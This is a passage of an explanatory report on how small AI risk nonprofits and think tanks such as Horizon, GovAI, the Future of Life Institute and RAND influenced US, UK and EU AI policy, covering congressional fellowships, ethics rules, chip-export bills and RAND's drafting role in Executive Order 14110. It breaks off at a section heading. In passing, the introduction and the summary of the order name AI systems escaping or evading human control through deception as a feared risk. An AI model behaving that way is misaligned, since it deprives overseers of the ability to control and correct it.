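# How small AI risk nonprofits gained influence over national AI policy

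## The groups, the routes and how influence can be judged

An AI risk nonprofit is a non-commercial organisation whose main aim is to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include biological weapons made with AI help, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Many of the groups' funders and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The groups focus much of their attention on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

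Since 2015 these groups have tried to shape policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They pay for staff in government offices, advise ministers and officials, brief legislators, draft bills, press for amendments to other bills, campaign in public and, most recently, spend money on elections. Few groups do all of this, partly because the law bars some of them from doing so.

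### The groups and their size

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is best known for its open letters, but it also does policy work and makes grants. Its budget is large for the field. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, but $26.7 million of that was grants to other charities. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on pay. Its website has listed its full-time staff as "20+".

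GovAI, a research organisation in London, studies how governments and companies should manage AI, trains newcomers to the field and lends staff to government departments. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI ended that year with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, and spent $11.9 million, almost double what it spent in 2024. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, in Washington, supports placed fellows, who work in a government office or think tank while an outside nonprofit pays their salary. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from US tax filings, lists expenses of $222,005 in 2022, Horizon's first year, and $5.2 million in 2024.

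The advocacy groups that give staff numbers are smaller still. Encode, which works on bills in Congress and the states, describes itself as a "small advocacy team" and names ten staff, seven of them in Washington. The Secure AI Project also promotes state bills on frontier developers. The Center for AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks founded in 2022, combines technical research with advocacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. When *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) first reported the group's existence, its co-founder, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, was funding all of it.

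Two groups matter more in Europe. ControlAI began in Britain and talks to legislators about the risk of human extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. The Future Society has worked on EU rules, mainly the AI Act.

"Small" therefore means between ten and forty staff for the groups that publish a figure. AI companies can spend far more than these groups. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political camps around AI, records a single gift of $40 million from Anthropic to a political nonprofit, more than three times what GovAI spent in all of 2025. Small groups can also vanish quickly. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, has stopped nearly all its work and is looking for a donor to revive it, though its volunteers still offer free advice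 on draft bills.

Think tanks such as RAND and CSET often appear in the same stories as the small nonprofits, but reducing catastrophic risk is not their main purpose. RAND is a research corporation with well over a thousand staff and a long history of US government contracts, and AI is one of its many subjects. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is part of Georgetown University and was founded in 2019 to study technology and security in general. Its director wrote in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* that it quickly became the world's largest research organisation on AI policy. Both think tanks employ people who worry about catastrophic risk, and both have taken money from the same funders as the nonprofits.

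### What the law lets each group do

Most of the American groups start as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, which lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, the charity may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation. Many charities choose a fixed scale that lets them spend on lobbying 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of yearly spending and falling shares of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. On that scale, a charity with Horizon's 2024 expenses could spend roughly $410,000 on lobbying. Horizon declared no lobbying in the 2022 filing that Siviq reproduces. Advice to an agency on a regulation, nonpartisan research and testimony that a committee has requested in writing do not count towards the limit, which leaves charities plenty of room for influence.

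A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, provided that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and their names are usually not public. Many founders run one alongside a 501(c)(3) charity. The Center for AI Safety has a separate Action Fund, which Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* dates to July 2023. By that October, Matsakis had found a public filing for the center's first federal lobbyist.

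Supporting candidates with money requires another kind of organization. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may give candidates limited sums. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation has put several of these arrangements in place in about three years. Neil Hill Global Strategies, a Washington consultancy, has registered as its outside lobbying firm. The group's political committee, ARI PAC (2026), filed a federal report in June 2026 ahead of the New York primary.

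In Britain, a charity may campaign to change the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or back a party. A nonprofit company without charitable status has more freedom to engage in politics but gets less tax relief. Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who approach ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, so a nonprofit's own staff can meet a minister without appearing on it.

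The main disclosure tool in Brussels is the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which organisations state their funding, their lobbying staff and the policy files they work on. Commissioners and senior officials meet only lobbyists who have registered. Some member states keep their own registers, and the German Bundestag's includes a copy of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts.

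### How a rule comes about, and where an outsider gets in

A US federal statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, notes that stand-alone bills rarely pass. Most proposals have to be attached to a bill that Congress must pass, such as the yearly defence authorisation. An outsider's best chances to influence a statute are therefore with the staff who write the text, in committee hearings, and during the bargaining over those large bills. The president can move much faster by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke without Congress. Agencies write detailed regulations under existing statutes, usually after a period of public comment. States also make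 their own laws, unless Congress chooses preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In California, an outside organisation can become a bill's official sponsor, which means it publicly backs the bill and often helps write it. The legislator who carries the bill is called its author.

In the United Kingdom the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so bills usually pass only if ministers support them. Departments consult, publish their plans and have government lawyers draft the bill, which then goes through the Commons and the House of Lords. Outsiders gain most by reaching ministers, their advisers and the officials who write the policy before the bill is drafted. Secondment is one way to do this, and GovAI has lent researchers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Backbench MPs and peers can force a debate or table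 an amendment, but mostly they affect which issues ministers feel obliged to address. Much of British AI policy has needed no legislation, because ministers can decide to set up and fund a body like the AI Safety Institute without it.

In the European Union, only the European Commission can formally propose a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the proposal, and negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in closed meetings. Outsiders can respond to the Commission's consultations, sit on its expert groups, suggest wording to the members of Parliament leading work on the proposal, or persuade a national government to raise a point in the Council. They can also seek influence after a law is adopted, when officials and experts work out the details. A code of practice contains some of the details for the AI Act's rules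 on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in its drafting.

### The main dates

- January 2015: a conference in Puerto Rico leads to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, with over 8,000 signatures by the count of Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*.
- January 2017: a conference at Asilomar, California, agrees a set of AI principles.
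- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March to November 2023: the Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in AI development; President Biden signs an executive order on AI; Britain hosts a summit at Bletchley Park and announces its AI Safety Institute.
- August and September 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force; California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
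- July to December 2025: the US Senate drops a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws; California enacts SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act.
- 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices.
- November 2026: US midterm elections, in which AI-focused super PACs spend $72.3 million, according to Gage.

### Three grades of evidence

Those dates alone don't show that governments acted because nonprofits asked them to. Each case has to be judged on its own evidence, and the evidence comes in three grades.

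Documents are the strongest evidence of influence. A legislature's own analysis may name a nonprofit as a bill's sponsor, or an amendment's wording may match a draft that a nonprofit had circulated earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to connect Encode and the Secure AI Project with coordinated campaigns for AI laws in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The article is hostile to both groups, but its slant matters less than it would if it relied on anonymous quotes, because other people can check the records. A lobbying registration proves that somebody paid for representation, and matching text proves that wording was reused, but neither proves that the law would have failed or been weaker without the nonprofit.

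Accounts by participants come next, and their value varies widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), its president and executive director called the EU AI Act a milestone "that we helped shape". Encode lists eight "recent wins", including four laws that it "helped pass". These people were there and know things that no document records. But they also depend on donors who want results, and "helped" can mean anything from writing the key clause to signing a joint letter. A diary could confirm ControlAI's claim that it briefed over 200 parliamentarians. Its claim that its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament is harder to check because it concerns why other people acted, and the best witness would be someone on the Canadian side. An account is more credible when an official or an opponent confirms it, especially if it doesn't make them look good.

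The weakest grade is agreement, where a group asked for something and a government later did it. Other factors were moving policy in the same direction at the same time, the most obvious being ChatGPT. In October 2023, Matsakis described AI regulation as one of the hottest topics on Capitol Hill since ChatGPT's release the year before. A legislator who has just become alarmed will take more meetings with AI safety groups and introduce more AI bills, even if the meetings didn't lead to the bills. Companies lobby too. Some want what the nonprofits want, or can at least accept it, and a rule that passes may owe more to their consent than to anyone's campaign. Officials also have their own opinions. A minister who already fears advanced AI will pick advisers who share the fear, and from outside this looks the same as advisers persuading a minister.

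Election results show the same problem more clearly. Two super PACs that Gage classes as AI populists, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted eleven candidates in the November 2026 general election, and all eleven lost. But most of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warned that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

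Selective reporting makes the agreement between a group's requests and the law look better than it is. A group that makes thirty requests and gets four will put the four on its website. Failures are informative too, and the Future of Life Institute deserves some credit for including the veto of SB 1047 alongside the AI Act in its account of 2024. The California bill had been the centre of its US work that year. The governor vetoed it despite broad support, which suggests how much can depend on one person whom no campaign controls. Agreement is stronger evidence of influence when a group proposed an unusual threshold or clause before anyone else did and the same provision appears in the law, because coincidence is then unlikely.

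Theory can help a little with the cases that documents leave open. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre on existential risk and so belonged to the community he was describing, borrowed five conditions under which expert groups tend to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and in the news; the experts have access to decision-makers; there are respected data, and the experts' aims fit what institutions already value; the policy is at an early or technical stage; and the experts are credible and more united than their rivals. In 2020 he thought that most of this held for AI, but that the opportunity might be shrinking as the subject lost its novelty and became more political. He allowed that technical breakthroughs could keep posing new policy problems, as ChatGPT later did. The conditions give a reason to expect more influence over a technical code of practice than over a contested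 bill in an election year, but they cannot show that influence occurred in either case.

### What counts as durable

A group can have real influence over a policy that lasts only two years. From here on, a "durable" policy is one that is in force, has survived a change of government or an attempt at repeal, and is funded or enforced.

Each test catches something that the others miss. Checking that a law is in force matters because many statutes take effect months after they are signed, or in stages, as the EU AI Act does. Survival matters most for policies that rest on executive power alone. The Biden order lasted only hours after the change of president, and 80,000 Hours describes a similar reversal in semiconductor policy, where Biden widened the controls on advanced chips and Trump rolled back the broad ones in 2025. Money and enforcement matter because a statute can remain law for decades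 while no agency has the staff to apply it. The newest state laws have hardly been tested for survival, and the fact that no one has yet tried to repeal a law does not show that it will last.

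## Fellowships that place staff in government offices

Congressional staff write most of their legislators' bills, letters and hearing questions, but few staff are technical specialists. One aide who joined a House office in 2025 covers labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). A fellowship offers such an office a full-time specialist for a year at no charge. An outside organisation recruits the specialist, teaches them how government works and pays their salary.

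Offices accept fellows because they are short of staff. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites a Brookings count that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015 and the Senate lost 35. Technical staff are even scarcer. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says fewer than one per cent of AI PhD graduates enter government and blames slow hiring and low pay. Senator Ted Cruz has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot, co-founder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, said offices need in-house experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He also said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

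### From application to desk

Each year, Horizon starts recruiting before anyone applies to its fellowship. Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, scheduled a three-day workshop for August 2026 for people considering a career in AI policy and offered to cover all participants' travel and lodging, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The previous year's workshop drew 42 people.

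Applicants to Horizon's fellowship answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. For its 2027 group, Horizon wants applicants who know a technology but does not require policy experience, according to the call that Binghamton University shared with students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people from across the policy field. In April and May they look for a host office. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps fellows prepare for interviews. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and each office makes its own selection. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

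Horizon pays fellows from the start of their placement. Fellows with at least three years' experience or a doctorate get a base salary of $130,000, and a new senior grade for people with twelve years or more pays $190,000 or more. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. In 2023 the usual salary was $105,000. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Placements last twelve months, or six for junior fellows, and the host supervises the work. Some fellows serve a second term.

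The best description of that work comes from an older programme, TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since its first two fellows arrived in 2016. In 2018 the consultant David Shorr interviewed ten of its fellows and seven of their supervisors for an evaluation that TechCongress published. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on meetings with visitors to the office. Only two had worked on bills, and one on amendments. Supervisors particularly valued fellows in meetings with lobbyists, where someone who understood the technology could act as what Shorr called a "polite-but-firm bullshit detector". One fellow phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes succeeded. Another took over a departing colleague's job after two months.

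Ten people are a small sample, but their answers suggest that fellows mostly affect what an office notices, asks and objects to. Fellows also write bills, which TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists among their duties, but that work is slower and a one-year term leaves little time for it.

TechCongress treats a permanent job in the host office after the fellowship year as its clearest success. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, of whom 35 had become full-time congressional staff. One of the newest hires advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, among other subjects, and another handles export controls on emerging technology for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Once an office hires a former fellow, the nonprofit no longer controls the salary, but the former fellow still has the same expertise and contacts.

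### Who may pay a government worker

Newspapers usually trace these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, but it is doubtful that the Act covers fellowships in Congress. Both Politico and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* write that it lets a nonprofit pay fellows there as well as in federal agencies. The regulations under the Act, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), define a federal agency to include executive agencies, courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress. The definition also includes "similar agencies" but does not name members' offices or committees. Congressional fellowships have a separate basis in the ethics rules of each house.

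The Act lets executive agencies borrow staff from outside employers. The agency and the employer sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend for two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities, and the worker must have held a career position there for at least 90 days. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from OPM, the government's central personnel office. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed workers from taking part in matters in which their own organisation has a financial interest. Under the guidance, agencies should not offer them permanent appointments, and the programme is not meant as a way to change careers. The Act is therefore an awkward fit for Horizon's fellowship, which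 Horizon advertises as the start of a career in public service.

Members of the House of Representatives may not accept private money or free services for their official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. An office must not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist paid by a drug company may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

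Senate rules forbid fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and the supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much. The House requires no such report. POGO found that even the Senate hardly enforced its rule. It compared the filed forms with a directory of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs the largest of these programmes. Of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, 42 per cent had at least one of the two required forms on file and 30 per cent had both. The Senate kept the forms on paper in a records office.

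Even a complete form names only the organization that pays the fellow, not that organization's funders. POGO described fellows of an institute for Asian Pacific American political representation who correctly named the institute as their source of pay, although its fellowship had sponsors such as Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. Under the same rule, a Horizon fellow in the Senate has to name only Horizon.

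### Horizon's growth

Horizon began as a project inside Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder of AI risk nonprofits. Zwetsloot had been recruiting staff for CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and kept meeting technical people who seemed risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He had no charity of his own, so Coefficient Giving hosted the project and provided $2.9 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Horizon then became a separate organisation and looked for other donors.

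By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked in several of the offices leading the Senate's work on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Politico found that each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, or at think tanks such as RAND, which played a part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Photographs from a closed Senate forum with technology executives that September showed at least two Horizon fellows attending.

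This access is well documented, but its effects are much less clear, and the offices' answers to Politico weaken some of the larger claims. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. The Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with the licensing plan, which did not become law in that Congress. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he cited a fellow who had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme.

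The Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with placements in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. A programme with ties to both parties is less vulnerable to a change of power than an executive order is. Horizon has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in the executive branch as quickly as it can.

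The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a recent job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, that it has had more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. It now reports that over 90 per cent of alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge put the figure at 100 per cent when Horizon had placed about 50 people, so retention seems to have fallen slightly as numbers grew. "Policy" includes think tanks, so the percentage does not show how many former fellows work for the government.

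### Other programmes

Placing experts in government is an old practice, and Horizon is a small part of it. The AAAS directory of fellows goes back to 1973. AAAS's *Program History* reports nearly 4,000 fellows to date, and its *Who We Are* reports more than 250 a year on a budget above $16 million. About 30 scientific societies take part, and many choose and pay their own fellows. Some agencies also pay for their fellows. The US Agency for International Development, for example, took AAAS fellows under a contract that began in 2018.

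TechCongress is closer to Horizon in size and subject, and the two held a joint launch event on Capitol Hill in January 2026. TechCongress has a stricter rule about donors. It says it takes no corporate money and gets no more than 20 per cent of its budget from any one funder. It also says it turns away candidates with narrow agendas. Horizon declines corporate and government money too, according to a fundsforNGOs profile, but a single foundation paid for its start. Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology, the two fields in which that foundation most fears a catastrophe, whereas an AAAS fellow may be an expert on fisheries or soil.

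Europe has smaller versions of these fellowships. The Talos Fellowship trains graduates in EU AI policy, then places them in think tanks or helps them compete for traineeships in the EU institutions. The European Commission pays its own trainees, so a nonprofit cannot secure a placement there by offering to cover the salary. In Britain, the nearest equivalent is secondments like those GovAI arranges.

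### The GAIN AI Act

Chip export policy offers the best chance of tracing a fellow's influence on a particular bill. Many people in effective altruism want to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and so do many Republicans who worry more about China's army than about runaway AI. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for top-end chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

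Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Examiner found that while the fellow was there, and before the office drafted the bill, Banks's staff worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff on letters about the chip designer Nvidia and its dealings with China. The fellow is not known to have written any part of the letters or the bill. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office did not respond.

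The remaining evidence is opportunity and a shared goal, which is the weakest kind. Banks could easily have written the same bill without a fellow. Stronger evidence sometimes exists. In 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked a fellow by name for his work on an energy bill, while the American Nuclear Society was paying him $60,000 and publicly supporting the bill. POGO found that the fellow had already written on the society's blog about working on the bill. No similar evidence has surfaced about Banks's office.

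Horizon's profiles of its fellows are better evidence that some of them worked on chip policy. One profile describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". Another fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, and studied how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

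The GAIN AI Act failed. Nvidia lobbied against it, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Earlier that month Trump had said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which were more powerful than anything it could then sell in China, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of chip controls turned to the next defence bill. In June 2026 Sobolik, Moore and Birenbaum (2026), in *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter*, asked Congress to include new export provisions. Two of the three work for the Hudson Institute and FDD Action, organisations that take a hard line on China, so the idea has considerable support outside the AI risk nonprofits. Separate bills on chip exports and smuggling, including one to reward people who report smugglers, also got through committee in 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation,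 *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*), but committee approval is an early stage and the bills were still far from becoming durable policy.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that fellows should not draft bills, brief legislators or otherwise work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He was referring to Coefficient Giving's links to two frontier AI developers. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Stretton described the result as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". He does not object to fellowships themselves, and POGO places fellows too. However, POGO makes them promise to avoid issues that would benefit it, and talks to them only about employment matters during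 the placement.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned that paying for fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from. In Politico, he asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation.

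Horizon replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it neither screens for belief in long-term AI risk nor steers fellows to particular offices. It has a written policy of refusing donors who want specific policy outcomes. A spokesperson for Coefficient Giving said that the foundation played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the project, and denied that money motivated the foundation. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

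Politico had also found an August 2022 document that complicates the denial. In it, Coefficient Giving wrote that the programme would look at applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-run effects of technology. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and said that candidates need not share any particular worldview. An interest in catastrophic risk is different from a belief that the risk is high, so the wording doesn't prove that anyone screened for opinions, but it does show that in the first year the funder hoped for people who cared about its subjects. Horizon's later web page on the fellowship no longer contained the passage.

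The claim that fellows serve AI companies is the weaker part of the criticism. Neither Politico nor the Examiner identified a case of a Horizon fellow favouring a company, and the chip controls that some fellows worked on would reduce Nvidia's sales. Stretton's broader point is harder to answer. The ethics rules work best for sponsors with something to sell. A foundation that wants a law passed because it fears a catastrophe makes no money when the law passes, and it is unclear whether the law's passage counts as an "indirect benefit" under the House manual. Horizon takes no policy positions, so on paper its fellows have no sponsor's position to avoid. The positions belong to Horizon's donors, and neither house requires disclosure at that level. Those donors have become harder to identify. Horizon's two largest recorded gifts in 2024, $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through National Philanthropic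 Trust and Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's compilation of tax filings. Both pass on money for donors whom the filings need not name.

Fellows disagree with one another. Some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI, and these are better evidence of this than Horizon's assurances because anyone can read them. But a funder can shape an office's agenda without selecting fellows for their opinions. If it pays for specialists in AI and biotechnology, offices will have more time for those subjects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention and focus on distant dangers while present harms went unaddressed.

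### What evaluators have measured

No published evaluation measures whether these fellowships change policy. Shorr wrote that he had not set out to judge performance as a typical evaluation would. Founders Pledge interviewed current and former Horizon fellows and other people in Washington policy, and thought it was too early to assess confidently even the effect on careers. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits its fellows with "driving enactment" of a ban on imports from Xinjiang, but does not show whether the ban would have been enacted without them.

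The effect of fellowships on careers has at least been properly tested elsewhere. Harvard researchers followed more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships, none focused on AI, and compared those who took part with finalists who did not. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* reports that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the programme. The gap was smaller but still present eight years after the fellowship began. If Horizon's effect is similar, it has probably brought a good number of people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, though fewer than its retention figure implies, because some of its alumni would have joined government anyway.

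A similar comparison could work for policy. Most Horizon fellows turn down at least one offer, so each year some offices that wanted a fellow don't get one. A researcher with Horizon's records could compare the two groups to see whether offices with a fellow went on to introduce more AI bills, ask different questions at hearings or vote differently.

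## Advising ministers and officials: the US executive order of 2023 and the UK AI Safety Institute

Ideas from outside experts who advise a president or a prime minister can become national policy within months, because the executive can often act without a vote. Britain announced money for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and had a permanent institute by November. The EU AI Act, which did need votes, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

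The experts offer officials analysis of what AI systems can do, proposed wording for an order or a policy paper, and sometimes staff. Officials accept because, like the congressional offices that take fellows, they have few specialists of their own. Jason Matheny, the president of the research corporation RAND, told a Senate committee in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) that AI was moving faster than government could reform itself, and that the expertise needed to assess it was concentrated in the private sector. RAND supplies outside expertise to government, so Matheny had an interest in saying this, but few officials disagreed.

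Matheny ran the Georgetown think tank CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then moved to RAND. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda* quotes a 2017 talk in which he told effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that they could also influence government from outside, as contractors and think-tank experts.

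### RAND and Executive Order 14110

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, set out eight principles for AI policy, including support for workers, civil rights and privacy. In Section 4, on safety and security, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make AI companies report to the Commerce Department. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to disclose its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine what a model does), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order defined these models by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The fear of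 losing control of AI distinguishes AI risk nonprofits from most other groups that lobby on technology.

The order also set computing thresholds for reporting. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had very fast links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

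In December 2023 Politico reported on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, held days before the signing, in which Matheny said RAND had helped the White House draft the order. It also reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on Section 4 in particular. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated these findings in a letter to Matheny the following September. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its role and name everyone there who had advised the government on the order.

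RAND has described its part more modestly. After Politico's report, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. Neither statement denies that RAND sent the White House draft text, and both are compatible with Matheny's remarks at the meeting if he was describing his staff's work.

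Cruz went further and wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, who gave the recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before the signing. Readers can check Cruz's claim against *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), which contains all six.

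| What Alstott recommended | What Section 4 ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report and secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; Commerce proposes rules that make US cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Developers of models above 10^26 operations report what protection they have |
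| Independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models wait until the problems are solved | Developers report the results of their own red-team tests; no one gains the power to delay a release |
| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent |
| Gene synthesis companies and device makers check their customers | Officials write standards for checking customers; federally funded researchers buy only from providers that follow the framework |
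| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Officials write standards for screening sequences, enforced through the same funding condition; the order sets no length |

Cruz's claim is too strong. The order took up five of Alstott's six subjects, but it mostly required reporting where he had proposed requiring action. It omitted his boldest proposal, a safety review he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Its threshold for clusters was also looser than his. A leading AI chip in 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would have reached only about a tenth of the order's threshold.

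Even so, the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Alstott had suggested 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model, and the order used the same number. Both documents also combined reporting on AI training with the screening of synthetic DNA, which rarely appear together. Along with the recording and the reported drafts, this is good evidence that RAND shaped Section 4, and few cases of advice to an executive are so clearly documented.

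It is less clear who had the ideas first. Alstott had worked on technology policy at the White House and its National Security Council before joining RAND. Officials may already have been drafting the order when he testified, so the testimony could reflect their thinking as well as his. The order might also have included a threshold even without RAND's help. RAND is not an AI risk nonprofit.

Cruz's other accusations have less support. He presented the order as a plan to control speech, citing RAND's earlier work on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. Section 4 did call for a study of ways to label AI-generated content, but the reporting duties concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control. Cruz was right that RAND had links to AI companies. Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, and an adjunct RAND researcher,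 Tasha McCauley, served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. But he was wrong to call Coefficient Giving the charitable arm of these companies. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### CSET and the chip export rules of October 2022

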